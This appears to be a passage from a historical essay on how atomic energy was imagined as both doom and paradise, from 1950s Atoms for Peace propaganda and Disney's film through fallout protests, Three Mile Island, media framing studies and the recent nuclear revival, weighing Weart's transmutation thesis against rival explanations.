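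The campaign also used exhibitions abroad. Americans showed scientists a working reactor at Geneva in August 1955, and other displays toured Europe, India and Japan. In Hiroshima, in the spring of 1956, the organisers put the exhibition in the city's new Peace Memorial Museum and moved the relics of the bombing to another building to make room. For three weeks, visitors could see a good atom replacing a bad one, with isotopes and model reactors where the melted roof tiles had been.

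Some survivors nevertheless saw promise in atomic energy. When they founded a national organisation that August, they declared that their only wish, for as long as they lived, was to turn it away from destruction and towards human happiness. They recognised it as the same energy that had harmed them, and their hope was strong because of that harm. American propaganda alone does not explain this hope, though the exhibition had left the city just weeks before.

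Walt Disney's studio produced the best-known item of the campaign, *Our Friend the Atom* (1957), which was a television film, a book and an exhibit at Disneyland. The film begins with a story from the *Arabian Nights* in which a poor fisherman opens a sealed vessel and releases a genie that threatens to kill him. The fisherman tricks it back into the vessel and lets it out again only after it agrees to grant him wishes. In the modern half of the film, scientists are the fisherman, and the wishes are for power, for food and health, and for peace.

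Disney's film reassures children with a story in which the same power that threatens the fisherman comes to serve him. Newspaper cartoonists had drawn muscular genies escaping from bottles in August 1945, when the image was meant to alarm. Disney kept the genie and added a bargain. The film also shows how loose the link with alchemy had become by this time, since nothing in it rots or dies before it improves, and the fisherman gets better terms from the genie without changing himself.

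A comic of the same year, *The Atomic Revolution*, led readers from splitting the atom to generating electricity, according to Scientific American's *The Atomic Revolution*, and a series of films for high schools was called *The Magic of the Atom*. Borremans reports Weart's view that all this publicity spread the transmutation imagery further than ever by drawing attention to it, and that it could not outweigh public anxiety about weapons. The first claim seems right for Disney, since opening with a monster that promises to kill is a poor way to make viewers forget the bomb. The titles and plots can't show whether viewers came away more anxious.

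### "Between Hell and Utopia"

On 9 August 1955, ten years to the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, *Look* magazine published an article by David Woodbury, who had also written the book *Atoms for Peace*. The article's introduction expresses Weart's thesis clearly. It begins, "Our generation lives between Hell and Utopia," and explains that people's minds move back and forth between fears of doom and dreams of bounty because "the very force that can destroy the human race" can also create endless wonders.

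*The Utopian Promise of the Peacetime Atom* (Woodbury, 1955) begins in a Boston operating theatre. A patient with a brain tumour has drunk a solution of radioactive phosphorus, which collects in the tumour, and a nurse reads out numbers from a Geiger counter until the surgeons know where to cut. At Brookhaven, on Long Island, researchers irradiate oat seeds, throw away the plants that grow into "monsters", and within two years find a strain that resists a fungus called rust. Ordinary crossbreeding might have taken decades. Woodbury also describes radioactive gauges that control the thickness of paint, and radioactive piston rings that helped engineers develop an oil that needs changing half as often.

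Most of this has little to do with the force that can destroy the human race. A tracer is useful because instruments can detect tiny amounts of it, and Woodbury stresses that such amounts are harmless. The isotopes are linked to the bomb by their origin in reactors like the one that had made its plutonium, which is why he calls them the bomb's "peaceful descendants". The oats connect the promise to the danger more directly, since the breeders wanted the mutations that people feared from radiation and could discard the failures.

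The promise of power stations does depend on a property of the bomb, the enormous amount of energy in a small weight of fuel. Woodbury is surprisingly careful about this promise. He gives up on the atomic car and writes that atomic power "can't compete with coal and oil" at present. He says the first plants will go to places such as Greenland, where electricity costs ten times as much as in New York and a single plane could carry fuel for three or four years.

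Woodbury drops this caution when he looks fifty or a hundred years ahead. He predicts that disease will almost vanish, teeth will stop decaying and factories will make food under artificial light. He even finds a "hidden secret for peace" in the hydrogen bomb, claiming that people can explode as little of it as they like and that a piece of fuel the size of a match head would remove a good-sized hill. He assumed that the most frightening weapon in existence must be good for digging because it was so powerful. In fact, that much hydrogen, completely fused, releases only about as much energy as a few tons of TNT, too little to remove such a hill, and in 1955 the only way to set it off was with a fission bomb.

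His larger promises were mostly older than the discovery of fission or the bomb, as a comparison with earlier forecasts shows.

| Woodbury's forecast in 1955 | An earlier version |
|---|---|
| Engineers will melt the polar ice | Soddy's lost race thaws the poles (1909), and Wells's professor hopes to (1914) |
| People will explore the solar system | The lost race perhaps emigrates to other planets (1909) |
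| Energy will cost very little | A car runs 37 miles for a penny in Wells's novel (1914) |
| Atomic ships will cross the ocean | Aston's pint of water drives the Mauretania both ways (1922) |
| Disease will almost disappear | Makers of radium tonics promise cures for nearly everything (1920s) |
| Peace will be permanent | A newspaper connects atomic energy with eternal peace (1923), and Langer says plenty will end war (1940) |

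Most of the new material in Woodbury's article concerned real but modest achievements: tracers, gauges and rust-free oats. To get from better piston rings to a human Utopia, he relied on a vision that readers had been seeing in one form or another for almost half a century. He knew the vision was not new, and wrote of the happiness that "the atomic pioneers have promised".

He ends by saying that only war can prevent all this, returning to the image of a crossroads. But the peaceful future he describes is not entirely free of conflict. He predicts that atomic power will be "a major diplomatic weapon" within a few years, and the United States and Russia are already racing to bring it to poorer countries.

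### The pairing outside the United States

Almost all of these examples are American or British, and critics might reasonably suspect that atomic doom and atomic paradise were linked only in the United States, where Americans wanted to feel better about having dropped the bomb. Van Lente and his colleagues provide the best available test. They went through every issue of popular illustrated magazines published between 1945 and 1965 in the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, the two Germanies, the Netherlands, Japan and India. In about a thousand issues per country, they counted and interpreted the coverage of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, weapons, peaceful uses and protest. Van Lente remarks that Weart's earlier history deals mostly with the United States and is "vague about methodology".

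Two opposed visions spread rapidly around the world, one of a war that might end human life and the other of a world with cheap energy, better medicine and farmland in the deserts. Magazines in different countries used the same metaphors for them. Van Lente explains that the magazines copied each other's style, exchanged items and bought pictures from the same international agencies, sometimes printing the same photographs. This favours the idea that people passed the images on over the idea that every human mind produces them unprompted, so the resemblance is little evidence of a collective unconscious.

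In the Soviet Union, fear and promise arrived through separate campaigns. From 1948, Soviet leaders tried to turn worldwide fear of nuclear war into a peace movement, whose Stockholm Appeal of 1950 collected millions of signatures. The Soviet Union had tested its own bomb in the summer of 1949. The promise became prominent in 1954, when the Soviet Union opened a nuclear power plant and named it "The World's First". Sonja Schmid, who wrote the Soviet chapter, describes this as the start of a second race with the Americans, for the public's imagination. In November 1955, the British Paramount News newsreel *Atom for Power is Today's Slogan* showed British audiences the Russian station alongside their own unfinished one at Calder Hall.

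The Soviet state wanted to accuse its rival of warmongering and show off its engineers, so it had reason to publicise both the danger and the benefits of nuclear technology, whether or not anybody in the government thought of them as one image. This case shows that politics could link nuclear doom and paradise without much help from myth. Myth may still have played a part, since Soviet artists and writers could draw on the same stories as everyone else.

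Japan had experienced nuclear destruction firsthand. After initial reservations, its government still began an ambitious modernisation programme in the mid-1950s, with a major role for nuclear energy. At almost the same time, in March 1954, radioactive ash from an American hydrogen bomb test fell on a Japanese fishing boat, and the panic over contaminated fish strengthened the movement against the bomb. Fear of weapons and hope for reactors grew together, which is hard to explain if fear of one nuclear technology always spreads to the rest. Many Japanese seem to have kept the two apart, at least for a while, or to have felt, as bomb survivors did in 1956, that the country's suffering gave it a special claim to the benefits of nuclear energy.

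India is the hardest case for a theory that links the promise of plenty to the fear of extinction. Its political and scientific leaders took up civilian nuclear technology immediately after independence in 1947, to modernise the country and shed the stigma of colonial rule. They only began debating whether India needed nuclear weapons after the war with China in 1962 and the first Chinese test in 1964. Indian readers did hear about the danger, and Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru was a prominent critic of bomb tests. But the reactor stood for a modern nation, and Indian politics was enough to give it that meaning. Four fifths of the population could not read, and most people were completely unaware of the subject, according to the chapter on India.

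Van Lente's method of counting can show that fear and hope appeared in the same magazine, but not that anyone connected them. A magazine could print a bomb test one week and an atomic ship the next without linking the two. He also assumes that oppositions between good and bad, or hope and doom, structure all stories, and he calls the contrast between constructive and destructive uses a commonplace of writing about new technologies, "greatly enhanced" for nuclear energy. On that view, atomic doom and atomic paradise are an extreme case of something ordinary, whereas Weart's argument requires them to be more than that.

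The strongest hints of a real connection between the promises and the fear come from coverage in which an editor was trying to show only the benefits of nuclear energy. Van Lente's *Stories of Atomic Power in Dutch Popular Media* (2009) follows the weekly *Panorama* from 1946 to 1962. The magazine helped the Dutch government with its heavy promotion of nuclear energy in the second half of the 1950s, but it also undermined the message and grew more suspicious of physicists and politicians. It had no political line and mainly followed its readers' mood. Photographs sometimes weakened the positive message by showing the protective equipment doctors wore in stories about healing. One caption in the eight-country study reads: "The atom cures. But doctor and nurse are exposed to danger."

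## Why did the promise of paradise fade while the fear lasted?

On 16 September 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the AEC, told a meeting of science writers that their children would enjoy "electrical energy too cheap to meter". *‘We Are All Harrisburg’* (Del Pero, 2015) begins its account of American nuclear power with this promise. A week after Strauss spoke, the Japanese fisherman Aikichi Kuboyama died in hospital. Ash from an AEC hydrogen bomb test had fallen on his boat in March.

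The promise of paradise and the death came from the same agency. Over the next 25 years the promise lost most of its force, while the fear spread from bombs to reactors. Anyone who thinks atomic doom and atomic paradise are parts of a single image has to explain why only the promise faded.

### Fallout

The test, Castle Bravo, took place at Bikini atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. The bomb's designers expected a yield of about six megatons and got fifteen, roughly a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The fireball drew up powdered coral, which mixed with the radioactive remains of the bomb and fell as white ash well beyond the area the Americans had closed to shipping. The ash covered the 23 men aboard the *Lucky Dragon*. Kuboyama's last words were a prayer that he would be the last victim of an atomic or hydrogen bomb. Weart recounts that millions of Japanese stopped eating fish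 or letting their children go into the sea.

Finer dust stayed in the air longer and came down everywhere. *Fallout* (Boyer, 1998) describes how journalists took the word "fallout" from atomic scientists and used it to report that strontium-90 was reaching pastures, cows, mothers' milk and babies' teeth. Strontium, like radium, behaves chemically like calcium and settles in bone, so the danger resembled the one that had harmed the dial painters. But the painters could sue their employer, and Byers had bought his radium as a tonic. Nobody could avoid fallout by changing jobs or giving up a tonic, and governments were responsible for it. This may be why fallout led to mass protest, while radium had led mostly to lawsuits.

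In Weart's view, radiation had seemed a mixture of good and bad magic, but after fallout it began to seem "only evil, a sort of ultimate pollution", although radiation still helped millions of cancer patients. He adds that this was the first time many people saw part of science as wholly evil. That is doubtful, since poison gas had a similar reputation after 1918.

The American campaign against testing was broad. By late 1959, 77 per cent of Americans wanted to continue the temporary pause in testing. In May 1960, thousands went to Madison Square Garden to hear speakers ranging from a former Republican presidential candidate to the socialist Norman Thomas. Weart notes that even the protest leaders knew fallout was far from a leading cause of death, and he calls it a "stalking-horse" for nuclear war. The leaders hoped a test ban would be a first step towards ending the arms race.

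In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to test only underground, though France and China went on testing in the open air for years. The protest movement then collapsed at a speed Boyer finds astonishing. Only 25 delegates came to the Student Peace Union's convention the following spring, and the organisation disbanded. Yet the United States carried out more tests in the five years after the treaty than in the five before. People had protested about one part of the nuclear danger, the fallout in their food, and they largely stopped when that threat receded.

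### Monsters, monks and a robot boy

Popular fiction began to drop the promise of atomic paradise while most people still believed in it. *Godzilla* reached Japanese cinemas in November 1954, less than two months after Kuboyama's death. In the film, hydrogen bomb tests disturb a prehistoric creature, which flattens Tokyo. A scientist named Serizawa has invented a device that destroys the oxygen in water, and has kept it secret in the hope of finding a peaceful use. He lets the authorities use it once, then burns his notes and dies on the seabed with the monster so that nobody can make him build another. He gives up whatever good his discovery might do in order to be rid of the danger. Wells's Holsten had also thought of burning his papers, but decided that somebody else would only repeat the work.

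In the American film *Them!*, ants twelve feet long emerge from the New Mexico desert where the first atomic bomb exploded and head for the storm sewers of Los Angeles. Boyer traces such films to fear of genetic damage from fallout. But *Them!* opened in June 1954, less than four months after the Bravo test, so the studio must have made most of it before the fallout scare began. This supports Weart's claim that the images came before the scare. Radiation can't turn ants into giants, and Weart sees these monsters as an expression of the old idea that rays carry a magical life-force. At the end of the film, the army burns the nest and the country survives, but it gains nothing else.

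The main exception to this decline is Osamu Tezuka's comic *Astro Boy*, whose Japanese title means "Mighty Atom". It started in 1952 and became a television series in 1963. Its robot hero runs on atomic energy and has a sister called Uran and a brother called Cobalt. A scientist builds him to replace a dead son and then rejects him, much as in *Frankenstein*, but the boy turns out kind and protects people. Tezuka worried about how humans would treat robots, but hardly at all about the hero's atomic power. The friendliest atomic character of the period came from Japan, the country with the most reason to fear the atom, in the same years as Godzilla.

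Novelists offered darker versions, such as Nevil Shute's *On the Beach* (1957), in which fallout from a war in the northern hemisphere drifts towards Australia, where the last people alive wait for it. Eisenhower's director of civil defence complained to the cabinet that the 1959 film adaptation left viewers feeling utterly hopeless, and other officials feared that audiences would consider radical solutions instead of practical disarmament.

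In Walter Miller's *A Canticle for Leibowitz* (1959), the promise of paradise survives only briefly. After a nuclear war, monks in the American desert preserve scraps of science that they don't understand. Over many centuries people recover electric light, then spaceflight, then nuclear weapons, and they destroy the world again as a few monks leave for the stars. Miller's civilisation, like Soddy's lost race, rises to mastery and falls, and whatever people learn from the first war doesn't last.

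In *Nuclear Fables*, Dorney (1997) finds two waves of nuclear fiction, which peaked at the end of the 1950s and in the mid-1980s. Very few of the stories end with the end of the world. N. P. Figgis's *The Fourth Mode* (1989) does, and its last pages are black. Maggie Gee's *The Burning Book* (1983) also represents nuclear war with black pages, but the text resumes after three of them. In most of these books, the end leads to a new beginning. In Pat Frank's *Alas, Babylon* (1959), for instance, the people of a small Florida town learn to live on fish and oranges, and some of them become better people for it.

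The old story of ruin followed by renewal therefore remained popular, but in the best-known examples the new world no longer ran on atomic power. In Wells's novel, the energy that burned the cities later feeds the survivors, while Frank's survivors manage without electricity.

### Anders and the missing kingdom

The German philosopher Günther Anders argued that nuclear war could not lead to renewal. In *Apocalypse without Kingdom*, an essay from around 1960, he asks readers used to happier endings to think about a "naked apocalypse", one that "consists of mere downfall" with nothing after it.

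Anders thought it was new to expect an apocalypse with no paradise after it. Jews and Christians had expected the end of the world to bring the kingdom of God, and communists expected a classless society after the revolution. Liberal believers in progress expected the kingdom without any apocalypse beforehand. All of them assumed that history was leading to a better world. Anders thought this habit left people unable to comprehend a weapon that could end history, a condition he called apocalypse-blindness.

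Anders's argument bears directly on Wells, because both the moral shock and the world republic require survivors. Two hundred burning cities would leave plenty, but several thousand hydrogen bombs and their fallout might not. Brewer (2026), in *Apocalypse-Blindness and Insight*, explains that Anders saw the invention of the bomb as the last real novelty in history, because everything since has happened under the possibility of a final end. In Anders's view, people could at most postpone that end indefinitely. Brewer notes that philosophers concerned with extinction and climate change are now rediscovering Anders's work.

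Anders's argument works only if nuclear war would kill everyone, or nearly everyone, and that is far from certain. Even if he was right, the argument defeats only the version of the transmutation image in which paradise comes after ruin. It doesn't apply to the crossroads version, in which people reach paradise by avoiding war. A reader in 1960 could have agreed with Anders and still expected reactors to water the deserts. Anders eventually rejected that hope too. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, he insisted that every nuclear reactor was a bomb.

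### The golden age of the 1960s

Most Americans did not make that connection during the fallout years. In a national survey in 1956, two years after Bravo, three quarters of respondents supported nuclear power. The Port Huron Statement, written by radical students in 1962, described how "monster cities" could be broken up into smaller communities with nuclear electricity.

Official promises became more extravagant after the test ban. Glenn Seaborg, the chemist who ran the AEC through the 1960s, forecast medical wonders, abundant crops and a "junkless society" that would use nuclear energy to process its waste. In 1967 President Johnson gave a speech titled "Nuclear Power: Key to a Golden Age of Mankind". Power companies believed enough of these promises to invest. According to Del Pero, they committed to 68 reactors between 1966 and 1968, compared with 22 in the previous eleven years. Competition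 among manufacturers, large government subsidies and cities' desire for cleaner air also encouraged the orders.

Boyer suggests that the promise helped the public stop thinking about weapons. He describes a kind of psychological trade in which glowing pictures of the peaceful atom obscured the dark ones. He also lists other reasons: the treaties looked like progress, the missiles were out of sight, and nuclear strategy had become too technical for outsiders to follow. If he is right about the trade, the promise flourished because people had put the fear out of their minds, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each side of the image evokes the other.

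### From bombs to reactors

Weart thinks the fear had only gone quiet. As long as missiles could kill everyone within half an hour, the word "nuclear" made people anxious, though they scarcely admitted it. Bomb tests had moved underground, but power stations were being built in plain sight. The stations produced the same kind of radioactive material as bombs, and by about 1970 people had extended their horror of fallout to them. Reactor waste disturbed people more than any other industrial waste. Reactors had also become a symbol of modern industrial society, so people who wanted to fight military, industrial or bureaucratic power could do so by protesting at a nuclear plant.

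Weart also offers a less flattering explanation, that journalists, professors, film stars and leaders of public interest groups did most to build this symbol, and that such people gain influence when traditional industrial authorities lose it. Surveys did find that people in these professions were more opposed to reactors than others were. What he calls the purest case is Eastern Europe around 1990, where, after forty years of pro-nuclear propaganda, people said they would sooner "live in the forest with candles" than have a reactor. But that was only a few years after Chernobyl, and people who had lived through it had reason to fear reactors without any influence from journalists.

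Del Pero gives four causes for the decline, and none of them requires an ancient image:

1. **Environmentalism.** Many Americans had begun to object to the waste and pollution that came with postwar prosperity.
2. **Distrust.** Failed government schemes at home and abroad had damaged the public's faith in experts and politicians, and nuclear power depended on that faith.
3. **Bad business judgement.** Power companies promised too much, and after the oil shock of 1973 they did not foresee that people would use less energy.
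4. **Regulation.** New laws required companies to study the environmental effects of their plants and gave citizens ways to delay or block them in court.

Many of the early objections also had little to do with doom. Conservationists stopped a plant at Bodega Bay, California, to protect a scenic harbour. Fishermen at Seabrook, New Hampshire, worried that warm water from a reactor would hurt their catch. In very conservative Kern County, California, 70 per cent of voters rejected a plant after a campaign that united environmentalists and large farming businesses against Los Angeles.

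The timing supports Del Pero, because the industry's expansion had stalled before any accident frightened the general public. By 1975, power companies had postponed 122 of the 191 reactors under construction and cancelled nine, and between 1975 and 1978 they ordered only eleven.

Cost and fear are hard to separate, though. According to Weart, legal obstacles and delays had helped make nuclear electricity uncompetitive by 1979, and opponents created many of those obstacles because they were afraid. Del Pero agrees that activism raised costs. Fear probably explains part of the cost, but it can't explain the fall in demand after the oil shock.

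The AEC's conduct also linked bombs to reactors. The agency tested the weapons, promoted civilian reactors and was supposed to keep those reactors safe. Federal officials had played down the danger of fallout in the 1950s, and the public found out, so people had good reason to doubt the AEC when it vouched for reactors. Weart reports that the biologist Barry Commoner, who became a prominent environmentalist, credited the AEC with first teaching him about the environment, in 1953. In 1963 a former chairman of the commission told a meeting of nuclear scientists and executives that they had to become more open to criticism, and they booed him. People could have come to dread reactors as well as bombs simply because the same agency was in charge of both, even if myth played no part.

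In the breeder reactor, the promise and the danger really were inseparable. An ordinary reactor gets most of its energy from uranium-235, which makes up less than one per cent of natural uranium. A breeder turns the rest into plutonium and can produce more fuel than it consumes. Seaborg called it "the nuclear Goddess of Fertility", and it was the nearest thing engineers had to the unlimited energy Soddy imagined. But plutonium can also be used in bombs. Jimmy Carter, who had trained in nuclear engineering as a naval officer, warned in 1976 that by 1990 reactors in developing countries would produce enough plutonium each year for 3,000 bombs the size of Hiroshima's. As president he tried and failed to cancel the breeder project at Clinch River, Tennessee. Fear of proliferation had weakened the project, but Congress ended it in 1983 because of its cost. The estimate had risen from $400 million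 to $8 billion, and even conservative critics called the project a waste.

### Three Mile Island

At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, pumps failed at the Three Mile Island plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. A valve opened to relieve the pressure and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and thought the reactor had too much water, so they shut off the emergency supply. Part of the core melted. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a similar accident, had opened in American cinemas less than two weeks earlier.

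Officials advised about 3,500 people to leave, and around 150,000 left. Most later studies found little or no effect on health, though a few researchers dispute them.

That summer, several residents told interviewers from nearby Dickinson College that they had thought of Hiroshima. One pictured the great cloud and then "total devastation and nothing". A power reactor can't explode like an atomic bomb because its uranium is not enriched enough, and the presenter Walter Cronkite had told CBS news viewers that experts ruled out such an explosion. *Nuclear Cognition*, from the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours nuclear power, treats such confusion of reactors with weapons as typical of the public.

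These interviews are good evidence for Weart's view that people had joined bombs and reactors in their minds, but weaker evidence for an archaic source. Their coordinator pointed out that Hiroshima was the only model of nuclear disaster people had, and nothing Del Pero quotes from them suggests that the accident reminded anyone of the garden. He concludes that after 1979 public debate had no room for nuclear "fantasies and wonders". Supporters could still defend reactors, but as an agonising necessity.

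### Seven ways to write about a reactor

In 1989 the sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani published a study of how American media had presented nuclear power since 1945. They sorted coverage from television news, newsmagazines, editorial cartoons and syndicated opinion columns into "packages", each with a central idea and its own metaphors and slogans. *Framing Nuclearity* (Mažeikienė, Kasperiūnienė and Tandzegolskienė, 2021), which applies the method to Lithuanian news sites, lists five of the packages. The other two are energy independence and public accountability. The last column of the table below compares all seven with the transmutation image.

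| Package | Central idea | Paradise or doom |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | Nuclear power brings growth, and a modern society should commit itself to it | Paradise, in its stronger forms |
| Energy independence | Reactors free the country from foreign oil | Neither |
| Soft paths | Small-scale, renewable energy suits a better way of living | Paradise, but without reactors |
| Public accountability | Companies and officials put their own interests before safety | Neither |
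| Not cost-effective | Reactors cost more than they are worth | Neither |
| Runaway | People have released a power they can't control | Doom |
| Devil's bargain | The benefits are real, but a terrible price will follow | Both |

Until about 1970, the "progress" frame had almost no competition in coverage of nuclear power. Journalists had no ready way to present a reactor as a threat, and when fuel melted in the Enrico Fermi reactor near Detroit in October 1966, the accident got little national attention. It also released very little radiation and required no evacuation. After Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, according to Big Think's *Going Nuclear*, the "runaway" and "public accountability" frames prevailed. Gamson and Modigliani pointed out that support for nuclear power was already falling before Three Mile Island, and that it recovered somewhat once the publicity died down.

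Only the devil's bargain package joins paradise and apocalypse as the single-image thesis requires, with the benefits coming first and the ruin later. The runaway package keeps only the apocalypse. Its main metaphor was a genie that nobody could put back in the bottle, which is Disney's story without the bargain. Public accountability, one of the two packages that did best after the accidents, is a complaint about dishonest companies and weak regulators and contains no apocalypse.

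Soft paths shows that some of the hope moved to sunlight and wind, which its supporters also expected to bring a cleaner and more peaceful society. Olds's *From Hiroshima to Three-Mile-Island* applies a similar method to opponents' rhetoric and names two of its four phases "Mirage", which suggests that opponents attacked the promise as an illusion as well as warning of danger.

Experience could also discredit the promise of paradise more easily than the threat of war. Strauss had promised cheap electricity to a particular generation, and by 1979, when reactors produced 11.3 per cent of the country's power, that generation could compare the promise with its electricity bills. Nuclear war was still possible. Fear of it came back strongly in the early 1980s, as relations with the Soviet Union worsened, but hope for a nuclear golden age did not. Powell, in a master's thesis at the University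 of Chicago, found that expectations of imminent war peaked in 1982. *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, can't have caused that peak, because some 100 million Americans watched it a year later.

### The revival

In September 2024 the owner of Three Mile Island agreed to restart the plant's undamaged reactor and sell its electricity to Microsoft for twenty years. Governments have changed their minds too. Germany decided to give up nuclear power after the Fukushima disaster of 2011, and *Risk to Reward* (Ainsworth, 2026) reports that Chancellor Friedrich Merz now calls the decision a "serious strategic mistake". Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has also regretted the decline of nuclear capacity in Europe.

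The arguments for the nuclear revival are mostly about carbon emissions and secure supplies, rather than the end of disease that Laurence and Woodbury would have offered readers. Ainsworth describes a shift from catastrophic risk to "necessary reward", and "necessary" is much closer to Del Pero's agonising necessity than to Seaborg's golden age. Ainsworth's main example is Ontario, where most politicians support nuclear power and the public company that runs the reactors has advertised them in a campaign called "Recast Nuclear". Ainsworth analyses the campaign as an effort to communicate risk through numbers and comparisons of scale.

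Ainsworth also argues that promise and peril are permanent features of nuclear energy, because both its physical nature and its culture keep producing them. That is true if a moderate benefit such as dependable electricity counts as a promise, but the transmutation image needs an extreme one. The extreme peril has survived, since the warheads still exist and people near proposed waste sites, including one at South Bruce in Ontario, still argue about material that will stay dangerous for thousands of years.

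Entrepreneurs still use some of the older language. In *Nuclear Is Not the Solution* (2024), the physicist M. V. Ramana, a critic of the industry, quotes John Deal, who founded a company to sell small reactors. Deal said in 2010 that the company's purpose was to clean water in Africa, and that with energy "you can have all the clean water you want". Soddy made the same link between energy and water when he described a lost race that watered its deserts.

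The larger hope in the current revival is that reactors will help prevent a climate disaster. As early as 1991, Weart wrote that reactors would either save people from the greenhouse effect or poison their descendants. The stakes are again very high, but even the best outcome is a world that stays roughly as it is.

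## Was it one image, or two ideas with separate causes?

From the 1960s on, people kept their fear of atomic ruin but gradually lost their hope of atomic paradise. Two ideas with separate causes could easily diverge this way, but Weart has to explain why a single image would split. Separate causes are also easy to find. Frightened people want comfort, companies want customers, and concentrated energy is both useful and dangerous. Weart accepts most of these causes himself, so the disagreement is about whether the transmutation image explains anything they don't.

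### Promises that physics did not suggest

Weart's best evidence is how strange some of the early promises were. Pierre Curie's measurements of the heat from radium gave people a reason to think about engines and explosives, but no reason to expect that radium would raise the dead. Alchemists, though, had expected one secret to perfect both metals and bodies. Allan Winkler, reviewing the 1988 book for Physics Today, quoted Weart's shortest definition of transmutation, "the passage through destruction to rebirth". Someone who had absorbed that idea would expect health, wealth and catastrophe together without doing any calculations.

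If Weart is right, writers should turn to alchemy when their forecasts are most extreme, as Soddy and Laurence did. A reminder of either the danger or the promise should also bring the other to mind. The evidence for this second prediction is weaker, because sellers of radium tonics promised only renewal and many novelists described only catastrophe.

### Comfort after Hiroshima

Boyer, in *By the bomb's early light* (1985), discussed atomic cars, artificial suns and cancer-curing isotopes under the heading "Anodyne to Terror", an anodyne being a painkiller. According to this compensation thesis, Americans had just learned that one bomb could destroy a city, and they wanted to hear that the same discovery would do some good. This explains why so many hopeful articles appeared in the autumn of 1945, and why editors printed them although Oppenheimer and other experts had doubts. It may also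 explain why the promises were so everyday, since a car that runs for a year on a pill probably distracts a reader from a burned city better than a philosopher's stone would.

Comfort can't be the whole cause, because Soddy, Wells and Langer had made such promises before anyone had a bomb to fear. The promises also didn't return in the early 1980s, when many Americans again expected a nuclear war, perhaps because people had stopped believing them. *81* (2013), a blog summary of Boyer's book, reports that some writers thought as early as 1947 that the benefits had been "badly oversold". But if a promise comforts people only while they believe it, Boyer also needs to explain why they believed it.

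The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who had interviewed survivors of Hiroshima, thought some people took comfort from the bomb itself. He called this "nuclearism", a dependence on nuclear weapons for safety and even a kind of salvation, and compared it to a religion. People who feel helpless before an overwhelming power may come to revere it and want it on their side. Lifton connects hope and fear more closely than Boyer does, because the believers look to the thing that could kill them for rescue. Laurence's rapture at the first test and Woodbury's search for a "hidden secret for peace" in the hydrogen bomb both fit this well. But the survivors who met in 1956 hated the bomb and still hoped for a great deal from atomic energy, so reverence for the weapon can't have been the source of their hope.

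### Publicity for both hope and fear

After 1945, powerful organisations wanted the public to expect great things from the atom. When insurance companies declined to cover reactors, Congress in 1957 limited operators' liability for an accident to $560 million. President Nixon later predicted, as Del Pero recounts, that reactors would produce half of the country's electricity by 2000, but they produced about a fifth.

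Publicity also helps to explain the fear. Weart says that a lobbying group of scientists at Los Alamos sent lumps of sand, fused by the first atomic test, to the mayors of 42 cities to remind them what could happen to their cities. Many atomic scientists wanted people to dread the bomb and to support research on reactors. A simple explanation of why promise and danger so often appeared together just after the war is that the same people were publicising both.

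Publicity works less well as an explanation for other periods. When Soddy gave his lectures in Glasgow in 1908, there was no reactor industry or atomic agency, although companies were already selling radium. If publicity were the main cause, people should also have mostly believed what they were told, yet after forty years of official praise, people in Eastern Europe strongly opposed reactors.

Weart thinks propagandists chose nuclear energy as a symbol because it already carried powerful associations, which is plausible for the grander slogans. But a good part of the publicity offered little more than cheap electricity, which appeals even to people who have never heard of the philosopher's stone.

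### One source of energy, two uses

The physical explanation needs the fewest assumptions. Anyone who thinks seriously about releasing the energy in a pound of uranium will think of both a fuel and an explosive. The explanation also fits what people wrote before 1940. They mostly paired great promises with great dangers when writing about energy, and rarely when writing about medicine.

Gordin makes a related criticism of Weart's 2012 book, which he reads as treating the connection between reactors and bombs as purely symbolic. He points out that reactors make the plutonium for warheads, and that the uranium for both comes from the same mines. Early naval reactors powered submarines whose main task was to carry nuclear missiles. People who knew any of this, or knew that the AEC was in charge of both reactors and bombs, had good reason to think of bombs when they saw a power station.

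The criticism is slightly unfair to Weart's thinking as a whole, because in 1991 he put technical facts first among his four levels of explanation. He also wrote, in a line Winkler quotes, that the effects of imagery "were strongest where they joined with the laws of physics". This view makes his thesis more believable but harder to test, since explanations from physics and from imagery then predict much the same thing in the most important cases.

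Physics can't explain how extreme the predictions became. Soddy cut his estimate of the energy by more than four fifths but promised just as much, and Woodbury said cheap power would stop teeth from decaying, which it doesn't. Weart's example on the fearful side is that firebombs burned 17 square miles of Tokyo in 1945, more than three times the area destroyed at Hiroshima, yet the atomic bomb came to stand for all the horrors of modern war. A defender of the physical explanation could answer that the Tokyo raid took hundreds of aircraft and Hiroshima took one. This is a good answer for the bomb, but no similar calculation supports the prediction that reactors would end disease.

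### Salvation by machine

The historian David Noble offered a broader explanation in *The Religion of Technology* (1997). He traced a belief among Western Christians, going back to the ninth century, that the useful arts could help people recover the perfection Adam lost in the Fall. Over the following centuries, monks, natural philosophers and engineers came to see invention as part of God's plan, and many of them expected the world to end fairly soon. Noble found the same belief in modern work on atomic weapons, space flight, artificial intelligence and genetic engineering. In his account, the atom was one of several technologies to which people attached this religious hope.

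American officials talked about atomic energy in religious terms. Del Pero quotes President Truman as saying that God had given Americans the chance to build "one single human community, on the highest spiritual level", with unlimited material resources. Lewis Strauss believed that a "Higher Intelligence" had decided man was ready for the knowledge. The country singer Fred Kirby wrote a song the day after Hiroshima in which the mighty hand of God gives atomic power to mankind.

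Noble's explanation covers the promises of peace and perfect health, which physics doesn't explain, and it doesn't require anyone to have read about alchemy. It also fits Soddy's garden, which was the Garden of Eden. But an American president in 1945 would probably have thanked God for any decisive weapon, so the religious vocabulary alone proves little. Truman's version also lacks the purifying catastrophe that the full millenarian pattern requires. The promise was just as popular in India and the Soviet Union, where Christian belief can't have been the main reason, though a communist might have found a similar story in Marx.

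In *War Stars* (1988), the cultural historian H. Bruce Franklin described a more specific tradition. He argued that Americans had believed since the time of Robert Fulton that someone would invent a weapon terrible enough to end war. Fulton, better known for his steamboat, built a submarine and naval mines around 1800 and thought they would make navies useless and the seas free. Popular novelists later imagined many such weapons. In Jack London's story "The Unparalleled Invasion" (1910), Western countries kill the population of China with germs, settle the empty land and enjoy a flowering of art and industry. The story presents mass destruction as the way to a golden age, but it doesn't involve atomic energy.

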